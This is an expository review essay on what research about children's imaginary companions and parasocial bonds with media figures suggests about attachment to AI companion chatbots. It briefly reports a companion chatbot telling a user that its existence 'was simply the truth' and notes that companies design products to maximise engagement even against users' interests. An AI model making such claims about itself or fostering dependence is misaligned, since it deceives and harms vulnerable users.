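# What research on imaginary companions predicts about attachment to AI companions

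## What imaginary companions, parasocial bonds and AI companions are

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that someone uses for a continuing personal relationship, such as a friendship or a romance, or as a confidant. Psychologists have had only a few years to study the resulting attachments, but they know much more about some older habits that look similar. Many children invent friends, many adults feel close to singers or television characters they have never met, and nearly everyone has at some point talked to an object, such as a car that wouldn't start, as if it could understand. People who write about AI companions often cite research on these habits, either to reassure readers or to alarm them.

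### Invented friends and distant ones

The usual definition of an imaginary companion goes back to Margaret Svendsen, who in 1934 described an invisible character that a child names and mentions to other people, or plays with directly, for at least several months. The character has "an air of reality for the child, but no apparent objective basis". Taken strictly, that last phrase excludes toys, but later researchers included them. Davis, Fernyhough and colleagues (2026) explain in *A cross-national study examining imaginary companions and face pareidolia* that a doll to which a child has given a personality seems to serve the same function in the child's thinking. Many studies therefore count both invisible friends, which have no physical form, and personified objects, which are toys or other things given a lasting personality by their owner. Children may relate to the two differently. According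 to the conference abstract *Let's Play Together!*, earlier research found that children tend to look after a personified object, much as a parent would, and to treat an invisible friend as an equal.

Some adults have imaginary companions too. Davis and colleagues asked 291 adults in Britain and China whether they had ever had one, and 11% said they had one now. The researchers recruited through social media, a university's volunteer pool and a paid survey platform, so the figure is a poor guide to whole populations. One British participant remembered a short, chubby sea captain with a pipe. One Chinese participant described a creature of white mist that changed shape, and another described an elegant older woman who gave guidance but sometimes got "out of my control". That last remark illustrates the illusion of independent agency, in which an invented character seems to its creator to act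 and speak of its own accord. People who experience this generally still know that they made the character up.

A parasocial bond is a person's lasting, one-sided attachment to a media figure or fictional character who does not know them. A fan may follow a singer for twenty years, take comfort from the songs and grieve when the singer dies, though the singer never knew the fan existed. Because parasocial bonds are one-sided by definition, researchers disagree about whether the term fits attachment to a chatbot, which replies.

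### Seeing minds and becoming attached

Both habits draw on mind attribution, which means treating something as having thoughts, feelings or intentions. Anthropomorphism is broader and means giving any human trait to something that is not human. Theory of mind is the skill of working out what others think, want and feel.

In an influential account, Nicholas Epley and colleagues proposed that people anthropomorphise more when their knowledge of human beings comes readily to mind, when they want to understand and predict something, and when they want company. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a systematic review, found that chatbots act on all three influences. They present a humanlike persona, they adapt their help to the child, and some introduce themselves as the child's friend. The review adds a fourth influence, animated characters whose speech and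 movements match.

Attachment is a narrower idea than fondness. The theory began with infants and the adults who look after them, and holds that stress or discomfort sets off an inborn urge to seek out someone protective. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, lists four markers of an attachment:

- The person tries to stay close to the figure, physically or psychologically.
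- Loss or long absence of the figure causes distress.
- The person turns to the figure for comfort.
- The figure serves as a secure base, so that the person explores and pursues goals with more confidence.

Celebrities and objects can meet some of these conditions. De Freitas argues that AI companions meet all four, but concedes that the evidence for the fourth is the most tentative. The fourth matters most for judging whether an attachment is healthy, because a person could stay close to a chatbot, miss it and take comfort from it while doing less and less in the rest of their life. People also differ in attachment anxiety, a lasting tendency to fear abandonment and seek reassurance in close relationships.

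### Chatbots as companions

The first well-known chatbot, ELIZA, imitated a psychotherapist in 1966 by matching keywords to scripted replies. Today's chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Developers then train these models on people's preferences among their answers, which makes them more likely to give replies that people like.

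Official definitions of an AI companion tend to depend on what the maker intended. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, describes a companion chatbot as one designed to foster a personal, ongoing relationship, and names Replika and Character.AI as examples. One bill before Congress, the CHAT Act, would cover only software whose "primary purpose" is to simulate friendship, emotional interaction, companionship or therapeutic conversation. Such a definition would probably exclude ChatGPT, although many people confide in it.

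Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users who used their chatbot for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30 such users. Some used Replika as a writing assistant, and some used ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. People can also come to use a chatbot as a companion without meaning to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, describe how someone who wants help with a tense email to a colleague starts to vent about the colleague, gets a sympathetic reply, and comes back another day to talk. Defining AI companions by how people use them covers these cases. It is also the better definition for studying attachment, because a bond does not depend on how the chatbot is advertised.

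Dependence is use that a person finds hard to reduce and that harms their wellbeing or crowds out other relationships. Talking to a chatbot every day is not dependence unless it causes one of those harms. Deception means causing a user to hold a false belief about what the system is, feels or wants. Someone who pretends that a chatbot loves them is not deceived, even if the pretence is absorbing.

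### How many adults do this

In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% said they use them for companionship, according to the Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Among adults under 30, about 20% use them for emotional support or advice, according to another chart from the same survey, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

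Three months later, Rainie and Husser (2026) classed 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users" in *The Rise of AI Companions*, a survey for Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. This figure is much higher than Pew's mostly because respondents qualified if they had used a chatbot in the past six months for any one of seven purposes, including to amuse themselves. Of those who qualified, 66% had used one for entertainment, 32% to discuss their feelings, 20% when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. As shares of all adult internet users, the 20% is about 5% and the 32% about 9%, close to Pew's 4% and 10%. So roughly one American adult in twenty turns to a chatbot for company, and one in ten for emotional support.

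Broader survey questions produce larger numbers. Shi and colleagues cite a national survey in which around 25% of users had at some time turned to AI for emotional support. *Cuddling up to the computer*, in the Otago Daily Times, reports that in Britain the government's AI Security Institute found that a third of its sample had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, though nearly one in ten did so weekly. The share is smaller when conversations are counted instead of people. Shi and colleagues report that emotional support makes up about 3% of interactions on general services such as ChatGPT and Claude. Someone who asks for comfort once in forty conversations is counted as a user in a survey but adds little to the share of such conversations in a company's logs.

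The wording of a question can matter as much as its breadth. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users that shares its title with the Elon survey, asked people to choose their main reason for using chatbots, and 11.8% chose companionship. When the same people described the relationship in their own words, 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". A survey that asks only for the main reason people use chatbots will miss many who see them as companions.

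User totals for particular products are the least helpful guide. De Freitas reports 2.5 million Replika users, Manoli and colleagues report over 30 million by August 2024, and the Otago Daily Times cites a company figure of more than 40 million. Presumably some of these figures include everyone who ever signed up, while others count only current users.

### Five points of comparison

An AI companion shares some features with an imaginary companion and some with a media figure. The table compares the three.

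| | Invented friend | Media figure | AI companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes its words? | The person who invented it | The figure or a scriptwriter | A language model, under the influence of company and user |
| Does it answer? | Only in imagination | Rarely or never | Yes, to each message |
| Is it always available? | Yes, though a toy can get lost | Recordings are, the person is not | Nearly always, while the service runs |
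| Whose interests does it serve? | Its inventor's | The figure's and the publisher's, besides the audience's | The user's and the company's, which can conflict |
| How does the bond end? | The inventor loses interest or puts it aside | The fan drifts off, the series ends or the figure dies | The user leaves, or the company changes or withdraws the product |

The first row probably matters most. If a child's invisible friend insists that it is real, the child made that up. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study of people with AI companions, one woman's companion told her, in a line she had not written, that its existence did not need her belief because "it was simply the truth". Some users help shape the character, and in the Elon survey 19% had named their chatbot and 16% had customised its personality. But they do not control what it says next, and it can tell them something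 false. A man in the interview study said that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, and that he still felt she existed. He sounds much like an adult describing an invisible friend, so users are not necessarily fooled just because the chatbot writes its own lines.

In the second row, the AI companion differs from the other two. A participant in the study by Davis and colleagues liked a toy rabbit because it always listened, but complained that it "can't respond to me". That complaint doesn't apply to a chatbot, which does respond. De Freitas counts reciprocity among the features that make AI companions unusually strong objects of attachment, and compares them on this and other points with objects, celebrities, pets and humans. The comparison leaves out invented friends, which would be hard to place in it because they do reply, but only in the imagination of the people who invented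 them.

Availability makes an AI companion more like an invented friend. Shi and colleagues point out that human support is often missing when people want it most, late at night or straight after a quarrel. A chatbot, like an invented friend, is available at those times.

Commercially, an AI companion is more like a media figure than an imaginary companion. *The role of imaginary companion in the life of only children*, a qualitative study, found that the companions relieved loneliness, gave the children someone to play with and helped them manage their emotions. An AI companion may do all of that for its user, but it also belongs to a company, and Shi and colleagues note that companies have reason to maximise time spent, messages sent and return visits. This conflicts with the user's interests when the user would be better off closing the app. An imaginary companion can be bossy or naughty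 (one British participant's doll would "bite" her fingers), but nobody profits from the time a child spends playing with it.

The company can also end or alter the relationship against the user's wishes. Manoli and colleagues report that when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users complained that the company temporarily brought it back. Viewers face a similar loss when a series is cancelled, but children with imaginary companions do not, unless the companion is a toy that a parent throws out.

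### What the likeness can prove

News outlets already compare AI companions to imaginary friends. The Axios article *AI companions* (2025) warns about them under a headline that includes the phrase "the new imaginary friend", taken from a report by Aura, a company that sells online safety tools to families. Earlier that year, UnHerd (2025) made the same comparison to reassure readers, calling AI companions a natural extension of imaginary friends, parasocial relationships and fandom, and suggesting that anyone who condemns them should also condemn Beatlemania. Scholars draw similar connections. The philosophical article *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development* moves from the finding that imaginary companions are common and harmless to a discussion of friendship between children and robots.

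The analogy between imaginary companions and AI companions supports both alarm and comfort, so it can't settle anything alone, but its details suggest what to look for. Davis and colleagues note that children with imaginary companions do better on some tests of theory of mind. If this is because the child has to supply both sides of every conversation and so practices taking another's view, an AI companion should help less, since the model supplies one side. If the benefit comes from having someone to confide in, a chatbot might do as well or better, because it answers. It may also be that invented friends do nothing for children's abilities, and that children who are already good at imagining minds are the ones who invent them. According to the article on children and robots, this question is still open. Each explanation predicts something different about people who use AI companions, and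 only evidence about those people can decide between them.

No published study appears to have directly compared people's bonds with imaginary companions and their bonds with AI companions. The nearest is a conference poster, *Do Adults View Virtual Characters As Friendship Partners?* (Aguiar, 2017), which asked adults about a virtual child and a doll. They saw the virtual child as more autonomous and as having more of a psychology than the doll, but thought the two offered similar social opportunities. These adults had no attachment to the characters, and they were asked years before chatbots could hold an open-ended conversation. A better study is feasible, since some adults have imaginary companions now and could answer the same questions about attachment, comfort and loss as users of Replika or ChatGPT.

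## Interviews and follow-up studies of children who invent friends

Most of what psychologists know about imaginary companions comes from asking young children about them. At first, many researchers assumed that children would not want to share a private fantasy with a stranger, so they questioned parents or asked adults to remember their childhoods. Marjorie Taylor, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, helped to change this. In *A Developmental Investigation of Children's Imaginary Companions* (1993), Taylor, Cartwright and Carlson interviewed four-year-olds directly and found them happy to talk. Three of the twelve children with companions had one that their parents didn't know about.

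### Phoning a friend who isn't there

The 1993 study compared 12 four-year-olds who had imaginary companions with 15 who did not. An experimenter gave each child a toy telephone and asked them to invite a friend to the laboratory. Children with imaginary companions called their companion, while the others called a real friend and had to pretend that the friend then arrived.

The children with companions joined in this pretence immediately. One companion arrived with an imaginary father, who took the chair, so the companion sat on the child's lap. Another had to cross town and took about eight minutes to arrive. Many of the other children said at first that nobody was answering or that the friend was too busy, and two refused to pretend at all. Judges used the videotapes to score how fully each child engaged in the pretence. The children with companions averaged 14.2 out of 15, and the others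 averaged 11.0.

Taylor and colleagues asked five more children with companions to ring a real friend, because pretending that an invented friend has come might be easier for a child who does it all the time. These children averaged 14.0. The group was very small, but the result suggests that the children differed in how readily they pretend, whether the friend was real or invented.

The experimenter also asked who could see and touch the visitor. Many children with companions answered that both they and the experimenter could. Children who had needed coaxing to pretend that a real friend was in the room gave much the same answers, though they plainly knew that the chair was empty. A "yes" therefore shows only that a child is playing along, not that the child believes the companion is real. Four of the 12 children with companions volunteered that the friend was pretend, and one of them explained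 that "she's not here for real".

At a second session, about seven months later for most of the children with companions, the two groups told fantasy from reality about equally well. In one task, the experimenter showed drawings of two boys, one who had a cookie and one who was pretending to have one, and asked which boy could eat it or save it for the next day. Children with companions got an average of 3.4 of the five questions right and the others 2.9, a difference that could be due to chance.

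### Whether children think the friend is real

Taylor and Mottweiler (2008), in *Imaginary Companions*, looked for signs of confusion in a larger set of interviews, with 86 children who had invisible friends. One child seemed to think her friend was real. Two more gave slightly unclear answers, such as "sometimes he turns real". The other 83 children, or 97%, showed no confusion. In about 40% of the laboratory's interviews, children brought up the pretence themselves. One four-year-old, asked how she had met her friend, replied, "I didn't. I made it up."

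Some evidence points the other way. In an experiment by Paul Harris and colleagues, which the 1993 paper discusses, children pretended there was a monster in a box and were then nervous about what was inside. Harris's group suggested that children might stop distinguishing the real from the imagined when the imagined thing stirs strong feelings and seems to be in the room. An invisible friend meets both conditions. Taylor and Mottweiler answer that adults also react emotionally to films and novels without mistaking them for fact, and they cite Harris's own later work in support.

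The standard interview may also miss some confused children. It begins by explaining that some friends are real and others are "make believe", then asks whether the child has a pretend friend. A child who believed an invisible friend was real could answer no and never enter the sample. The youngest child interviewed in 1993 was nearly missed in a similar way, answering no although a parent had already described a companion named Bla-Bla. When the experimenter asked about Bla-Bla by name, the child said, "Bla-Bla is my friend." Researchers who also question parents will catch some of these cases, but only when the parent knows about the friend. The true share of confused children could therefore be somewhat higher than 3%, though it is unlikely to be much higher, given how well children with companions do on the separate tests. Taylor and Mottweiler add that most of the children they have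 studied came from white, middle-class American families.

### Why the estimates run from 37% to 65%

*The characteristics and correlates of fantasy in school-age children* (2004) reports a follow-up in which Marjorie Taylor's group retested 100 of 152 preschoolers after three years. By the age of seven, 65% of the children had had an imaginary companion at some point. Taylor and Mottweiler give the same figure and add that it falls to 37% if only invisible friends count. Majors and Baines (2017), in *Children's play with their imaginary companions*, put personified objects, which are toys that a child has given a lasting personality, at 28%, which accounts for the difference.

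Both percentages describe children who have ever had a companion. Fewer have one at any given time. Majors and Baines cite a British survey of nearly 1,800 children aged 5 to 12, in which 43% of six-year-olds said they currently had a companion, compared with 19% of ten-year-olds. The percentage also depends on whom researchers ask. Davis, Meins and Fernyhough (2014), in *Children with Imaginary Companions Focus on Mental Characteristics*, counted 68 children with companions among 159 five-year-olds, but the mothers confirmed only 34 of them. Some of the other 34 children explained that the friend was a secret. Asking only the mothers would have produced a figure of 21% instead of 43%.

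Rates also differ by country, mostly for invisible friends. In a Chinese sample of five- and six-year-olds that Davis and colleagues cite in their British and Chinese survey, 26.1% had a personified object and 13.9% an invisible friend. A meta-analysis they also cite found that children in some Western countries report invisible friends up to ten times as often as children in Japan. Most of the research in this section comes from Britain and the United States, where invisible friends are common.

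### Friends who disobey

Invented friends are often less agreeable than adults tend to suppose. Taylor and Mottweiler found that many are bossy, argue, refuse to share, or turn up when they please. One child complained, "She hits me on the head and puts yogurt in my hair." Majors and Baines cite a study that classed 3% of companions as invisible enemies, most of them frightening or mean to the child who invented them.

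Some imaginary companions are often unavailable. One man told Marjorie Taylor about Hood and Bing, two invisible boys he had known between the ages of three and five. Hood was an ordinary playmate. Bing was cleverer and funnier but often too busy to play, so the child spent much of his time with Hood talking about what Bing might be doing and whether he would come. The man remembered longing for Bing.

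Bing seemed to the boy to have a mind and a life of his own, an experience called the illusion of independent agency. Small children cannot describe it in much detail, so for *The Illusion of Independent Agency*, Taylor, Hodges and Kohanyi (2003) studied adults who spend years inventing characters. They interviewed 50 fiction writers, recruited through a newspaper advertisement, flyers and word of mouth. Only 17 had published their work. The interviewer asked each writer to choose a vivid or favourite character and describe how that character had developed. Forty-six writers (92%) reported at least one instance of the illusion. Some felt they were taking dictation. One said her husband had complained about a character who seemed to live in the house, telling her that "the one who drank all the milk is your character".

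The 92% needs some qualification. The coders placed 22 of the writers at the lowest level of the experience and only five at the highest. The interview questions also became more leading, and the last was whether the writer had ever felt that the character was writing the story. A pilot study avoided leading questions by using answers that writers had posted on a website, where the only question was how they brought their characters to life. About a quarter of the 328 methods they offered amounted to watching the characters or talking with them. That is well short of 92%, but nobody had prompted these writers to report the experience, and the question was about techniques.

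Taylor and colleagues suggest that the illusion comes from practice. Just as an experienced driver changes gear without noticing, someone who imagines a character every day may stop noticing the work of imagining, so that the character's words seem to come on their own. If so, the illusion should be stronger in more expert writers. Published writers did score higher than unpublished ones (1.80 against 1.32 on a scale from 0 to 3), but the difference just missed statistical significance. Writers who remembered a childhood companion had the illusion no more than the others did.

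If this account is right, people can be surprised by a character, argue with it and even miss it while knowing who made it up. The illusion also differs from hallucination. *From Phenomenology to Neurophysiological Understanding of Hallucinations in Children and Adolescents* points out that children can often summon a companion at will, whereas hallucinations are involuntary, though it acknowledges that disobedient companions blur this distinction.

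### What the friends provide, and how they go

In 2002, the psychologist Tracy Gleason asked sixty four-year-olds how much conflict, nurturing, practical help and power they saw in each of their relationships. Some of the children had an invisible friend, some a personified object and some neither. They associated parents with help and siblings with conflict, and described real and imaginary friends in much the same way. Davis and colleagues cite this study among the evidence that children deal with imaginary companions much as they deal with real people. They also describe a later study by Gleason and Lisa Hohmann, which separated real friends who returned a child's friendship from those who did not. Children treated their imaginary companions like the friends who did, and would sooner tell a secret to a companion than to a child who didn't like them back.

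Majors and Baines collected questionnaires from 264 parents, most of whom responded after a BBC radio interview about imaginary friends. The parents thought that companions were mainly for fun and fantasy play, but they also gave many examples of a child using one to get through a life event. The parents who saw no disadvantages made up 88% of the sample, but that figure is likely too high, because people who answer a radio appeal about imaginary friends are probably fonder of them than most. Mothers' explanations depend on the kind of companion. In a study of 78 preschoolers that Majors and Baines cite, 38% of mothers whose child had an invisible friend attributed it to the child's need for a relationship, but only 10% of mothers said this of a personified toy.

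Imaginary companions come and go, though some last for years. In the sample of five-year-olds, mothers who knew of a companion said it had been around for 25 months on average. In the 1993 study, researchers saw 12 children with companions again after several months. Seven still played with the same companion, and the other five had new ones. One child seemed to have forgotten the old friend. Another said that Tompy had been a good friend but was defective and had died. This child would talk only about a small mouse called Gadget. Real friendships were about as changeable, since nine of the 14 children without companions still played with the friend they had described the first time.

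Why children give up companions for good is much less clear. Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2003 that researchers knew little about what becomes of the companions, and nobody seems to have followed a large group of children until their last one disappeared. The fall from 43% at age six to 19% at age ten shows that most children stop having companions, or at least stop reporting them. Majors and Baines note that older children sometimes deny having a companion on a questionnaire and mention one later. The usual explanation, that children no longer need the friend once school and real friendships take up more time, is plausible but rests mostly on adults' guesses.

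### Whether companions do children any good

The best-known claim is that imaginary companions improve theory of mind. Taylor and Stephanie Carlson tested 152 three- and four-year-olds for *The Relation between Individual Differences in Fantasy and Theory of Mind* (1997). They interviewed the children about their fantasy lives and gave them theory of mind tasks a week later. In a typical task, a child discovers that a container holds something unexpected, then says what a person who hasn't looked inside will think is in it. Among the four-year-olds, those who created imaginary characters did better, and verbal intelligence did not explain the difference. This group also included children who regularly pretended to be a character, so the study did not test imaginary companions alone.

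The 2014 study by Davis, Meins and Fernyhough found no such advantage. Their 159 five-year-olds took six standard tasks, mostly about false beliefs. Children with companions passed 4.2 on average and the others 4.0, and no difference remained after the researchers allowed for verbal ability, sex and family background. Most children scored below the maximum, so the tasks weren't too easy to show a difference. The researchers suggest that companions may go with a skill that their tests hardly covered, such as seeing that a thing can look different from another point of view. That could reconcile the two studies, but nobody has shown that it does.

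The same children did differ in how they talked about other people. When asked to describe their best friend, those with imaginary companions devoted 30% of their remarks to the friend's thoughts, feelings and wishes, compared with 13% among the others. Davis and colleagues conclude that knowing how minds work is different from being inclined to think about them. They also describe an earlier experiment in which children had to help an adult behind a screen pick out one of four similar pictures. Children with imaginary companions were better at naming the detail that set the picture apart, but no better at following such directions themselves. Both results suggest that these children pay more attention to what other people have in mind.

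None of this shows that the companion caused the difference. Davis, Meins and Fernyhough argue that the companion probably came first, because the children were in their first year at school and may not have known their best friends for long. But the children's interest in minds could have come before both friendships. In *Goal Attribution toward Non-Human Objects during Infancy Predicts Imaginary Companion Status*, Moriguchi, Kanakogi and colleagues (2016) tested infants in Japan before their first birthday. The way the infants attributed goals to objects predicted which of them would have an imaginary companion at the age of four. Babies under one do not have imaginary companions, so in this study the readiness to see minds came first. This fits the finding in *Imagining Others' Minds* that children who do more role play also anthropomorphise more.

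Sociability raises the same problem. Studies that Taylor and colleagues cite describe children with imaginary companions as less shy than others and as having more real friends, which contradicts the old stereotype that they are lonely and withdrawn. But sociable children may simply invent more friends, as well as making more real ones. The teachers and mothers of the 159 five-year-olds rated children with companions as no kinder and no more troublesome than the rest.

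Research on autistic children has found the largest apparent benefits, but the evidence is weaker. Davis, Slater and colleagues (2022), in *Autistic children who create imaginary companions*, surveyed 124 parents of autistic children aged 5 to 12, and 49% said their child had created a companion. These parents rated their children much higher on social skills than the other parents did (88 against 72, on a scale from 35 to 140), and higher on theory of mind. Their children were more interested in making friends but had no more close friends than the others. All the information came from parents, and those who pay close attention to their child's play might be more likely both to notice a companion and to rate the child's social skills highly. The statistics also imply that the main comparisons used fewer than 40 children, presumably because many parents left questions unanswered.

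The thesis *The bully in my mind* tested whether inventing a companion is good practice even when the companion is nasty. Among 107 children aged three to eight, those who had a negative relationship with a friend scored lower on social competence than those with a positive one, whether the friend was real or imaginary. This result went against the idea that inventing a companion is helpful in itself. Children who find relationships difficult may have difficult ones with everybody, including people they have made up.

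Researchers could settle the direction of cause by asking randomly chosen children to invent a companion and comparing them with the rest a year later. Such an experiment may be feasible. The British and Chinese survey cites an exploratory study, also led by Paige Davis, which reports that adults can teach children to create an imaginary companion.

### Teenagers and adults

There is less evidence about people past childhood, and it is less positive. The German psychologist Inge Seiffge-Krenke studied adolescents who kept diaries, some of whom wrote to the diary as if it were a friend. *Childhood Imaginary Companions and Schizotypy in Adolescents and Adults* (Zarei, Pourshahbaz and Poshtmashhadi, 2022) reports that a readiness to daydream best predicted who did this. *The Validation of the Free Fantasy Questionnaire for Children and Adolescents* cites research in which adolescents with imaginary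 companions had as many friends as their classmates did, felt as close to those friends, and were as good at taking another person's perspective.

Taylor, Hulette and Dishion (2010) studied 152 middle-school pupils at high risk of behaviour problems, a different group from the 152 preschoolers in the earlier research. Thirteen had an imaginary companion at the time, 31 had had one in the past and 108 never had. The 13 used more positive ways of coping with difficulties, but their classmates liked them less and their parents reported more problem behaviour. By the end of high school, however, they were better adjusted than the others on a combined measure. Zarei and colleagues cite the study as evidence that companions can be adaptive.

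With only 13 pupils, two or three of them could have changed the result. The low standing with classmates is also hard to interpret, because unpopular children may turn to an invented friend for company, or classmates may look down on a twelve-year-old who still has one. Either way, having a companion at that age was a sign of some present difficulty, which is not true at age four.

Adults are harder still to assess, partly because the reported counts disagree. The 11% in the British and Chinese survey is based on 31 people, but the survey's table of results by country adds up to 36, or 12%. The counts for childhood companions also differ, at 127 and 132, though these discrepancies don't change the general picture. In the table, 26 of the 36 current companions were personified objects, which leaves ten people, about 3% of the sample, with an invisible friend. One participant's companion was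 a toy lion kept since childhood, which had "always quietly accompanied" its owner. Some of the 11% may just be fond of an old soft toy. An earlier British study, which recruited through a newspaper and a book festival, found a rate of 7.5%.

Several studies link childhood imaginary companions to unusual experiences later in life. Zarei and colleagues questioned 255 Iranian adolescents and adults. Those who remembered a childhood companion scored higher on schizotypy, a set of personality traits, including magical thinking and odd perceptions, that most people have to some degree without ever becoming ill. In *Adult report of childhood imaginary companions and adversity*, Davis, Webster and colleagues (2019) found that adults who reported a childhood companion had more hallucination-type symptoms, but not more of the other early symptoms of psychosis. Childhood hardship accounted for part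 of the link. Children who are having a bad time may be more likely both to invent a friend and to hear voices later. Because these adults were recalling both the friend and the hardship, it is uncertain which came first. The older belief that an imaginary companion is itself a warning sign of mental illness is now discredited, according to *Imaginary Companions, Inner Speech, and Auditory Verbal Hallucinations*.

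### Four predictions for AI companions

If attachment to an AI companion works like attachment to an imaginary one, many users should feel strongly about it while knowing that it is not a person. Nearly all of the 86 children knew that their invented friends were pretend, and the children who complain about a friend's behaviour are often the same ones who explain that they made the friend up. Extending this to AI is an inference that may not hold, because a child knows that an invisible friend is unreal partly from having invented it. Someone talking to a chatbot did not write its replies, and has to rely on what they have learned about such systems to know that it is not a person. It is also an open question whether these users are pretending at all.

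Research on imaginary companions suggests that most AI companions will add to a person's friendships rather than replace them, though this is less certain for older people. Young children with imaginary companions have at least as many real friends as their classmates, but this correlation cannot show that a companion leaves friendships unharmed. The doubt about older people rests largely on 13 pupils in one study, and even they did well in the end. There is almost no evidence for adults, because surveys count their imaginary companions and measure their odd perceptions but include little about whether they have friends.

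The third prediction is that an AI companion will teach its user less about other people than an imaginary companion teaches a child. This is entirely an inference, and nobody has tested it by comparing the two kinds of companion. It assumes that imaginary companions improve social understanding, which the studies leave in doubt, and that the improvement comes from inventing both sides of the relationship, whereas a chatbot supplies its own side. But real friends also supply their own side, and children learn a great deal from them. *The psychological significance of play with imaginary companions in early childhood* observes that play with an imaginary companion lacks the immediate feedback that real people give, and a chatbot does give feedback. The prediction therefore also assumes that a chatbot is easier to get along with than a friend and so gives its user less reason to work out what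 someone else wants.

Finally, the bond should fade when the person no longer needs it, provided that nothing acts to prolong it. Five of 12 children had moved on within months, and fewer than half as many children have a companion at ten as at six, although five of the 50 fiction writers said they still had their childhood companion. The idea that children stop because they no longer need the companion is an inference. So is the condition that nothing acts to prolong the bond, because the studies include no case in which something did. If a company designs its product to keep an attachment going, research on children gives no indication of how long the attachment will last.

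## Surveys and experiments on one-sided bonds with media figures

Unlike imaginary companions, television hosts and pop stars have producers who work to keep audiences attached to them. Researchers have studied these audiences since the 1950s, and most of the studies are of adults.

### Intimacy at a distance

Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl coined the term "para-social" in a 1956 essay about radio and television. They noticed that hosts talked to their audiences as if to friends, and that many people treated the hosts as friends in return. One radio performer, the Lonesome Gal, received marriage proposals from thousands of listeners who knew only her voice.

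Hippel (2003), in *Parasoziale Interaktion*, explains how Horton and Wohl thought one-sided bonds with media figures worked. The host speaks directly to viewers, who stop feeling like onlookers and begin to feel part of a conversation. The host can't see them and has to guess how they are reacting. The more the host seems to adapt to that imagined reaction, the more viewers tend to react as expected. But viewers can only choose among the relationships on offer, not create or change one. Horton and Wohl considered this lack of real reciprocity the decisive difference from friendship, and treated other differences, such as the viewer's freedom to leave at any moment, as matters of degree.

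Horton and Wohl also thought that for most people these bonds add to a normal social life. As Groszman (2020) explains in *Revisiting parasocial theory in fan studies*, they considered a bond pathological only when it replaces all of a person's real relationships, or when it continues "in absolute defiance of objective reality" because the person believes that the media figure returns their feelings. Yet their essay also suggests that these bonds compensate isolated people by giving them a taste of "the elixir of sociability", and many later researchers treated compensation as the main point. Horton and Wohl offered examples and opinions, not data, so others had to find out how common each case is.

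### Losing a favourite character

Cohen (2003), in *Parasocial Breakups*, asked 381 Israeli adults to pick a favourite television personality, answer questions about their bond with that person, and rate how they would react if the personality went off the air. Nearly two thirds chose the host of a news, current affairs or talk show, and most of the others chose a fictional character. People with stronger bonds expected more distress. The correlation was 0.58, so the strength of the bond accounted for about a third of the variation in expected distress. The result was much the same among 82 high-school students.

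But most of the adults didn't expect to suffer much. Their average score for distress was 1.74 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the statement that they would feel they had lost a close friend averaged only 1.33. They thought they were more likely to watch the same person on another programme (2.65) or find someone else to like (2.44). Women reported stronger bonds than men but expected no more distress, and teenagers expected more distress than adults did.

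Part of the correlation may come from overlap between the questions on the two scales. The original version of the scale Cohen used to measure bonds includes an item about wanting to meet the favourite newscaster in person, and the distress scale includes one about trying to meet the lost personality some other way. People who want to meet a celebrity will score higher on both. This overlap is unlikely to explain the whole result, since a statistical analysis separated the two sets of questions almost completely.

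People may also misjudge how they would feel. In *Farewell on screen*, Möri (2024) avoided this problem by surveying viewers of *Emily in Paris*, *Bridgerton* and *Peaky Blinders* during real gaps between seasons and after the latest or final season. Viewers with stronger bonds again reported more distress, whether the series had paused, had ended for good or had an uncertain future. Average distress ranged from 1.50 to 2.26 out of 5, so real losses upset these viewers about as little as imagined losses had upset Cohen's participants.

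Möri also tested whether the link between bond and distress was stronger in lonelier people. It was among 244 viewers waiting for a season they knew was coming. Möri found no such effect among viewers whose series had ended or was in doubt, but those groups had only 92 and 64 people, too few to rule one out. Möri also describes an earlier study of the last episode of *Friends*, in which lonely viewers were more distressed regardless of how strong their bond was.

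Attachment anxiety seems to matter too. In a second report, *Parasocial break-up from favorite television characters* (2004), Cohen found that "anxious-ambivalent" people, an older category that roughly matches high attachment anxiety, expected to take the loss hardest. Like the first report, it covers 381 Israeli adults, probably the same ones, so it isn't independent confirmation. Studies of how bonds form offer some support. Tim Cole and Laura Leets found in 1999 that people inclined to want intense romantic relationships had the strongest parasocial bonds. Ellwood (2021), in *People with insecure attachment are more likely to form illusory, parasocial relationships*, described a study in which both anxious people and avoidant people, who are uncomfortable with closeness, were more likely to feel that a favourite character was relating to them in return. This suggests that a character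 on a screen may appeal to the two groups for different reasons.

None of these studies followed anxious people through an actual loss. Someone who fears abandonment may expect to react badly to losing almost anything, including a newsreader.

### Comfort from a favourite programme

Surveys can show who feels attached to media figures, but it takes experiments to test whether the attachment benefits them. The best-known experiments come from a group at the University at Buffalo. In *Social surrogacy* (2009), Jaye Derrick, Shira Gabriel and Kurt Hugenberg proposed that favourite television programmes can give people a sense of belonging when real relationships do not. Their first study surveyed 701 students, who reported turning to favourite programmes when they felt lonely, according to the University at Buffalo.

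In the next two studies, both experiments, the researchers first made some students feel that a close relationship was under threat, which normally lowers self-esteem and mood. The students then wrote about a favourite television programme or one they had no special liking for. In the first experiment, students whose need to belong had been aroused spent longer writing about a favourite. In the second, everyone had six minutes, and writing about a favourite protected the students against the usual drop in self-esteem and mood. A fourth study found that thinking about favourite programmes made words related to rejection come less readily to mind.

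The blogger Neurocritic (2009) points out that the result for feelings of rejection was only a trend, while those for self-esteem and mood were clearer. The paper's summary nevertheless lists feelings of rejection among the things that a favourite programme guards against. Neurocritic also notes that the students wrote about television but did not watch any. The researchers called their evidence preliminary. Even so, simple distraction is unlikely to explain the effect, because the study compared favourite programmes with others, and writing about any programme would distract someone from a quarrel.

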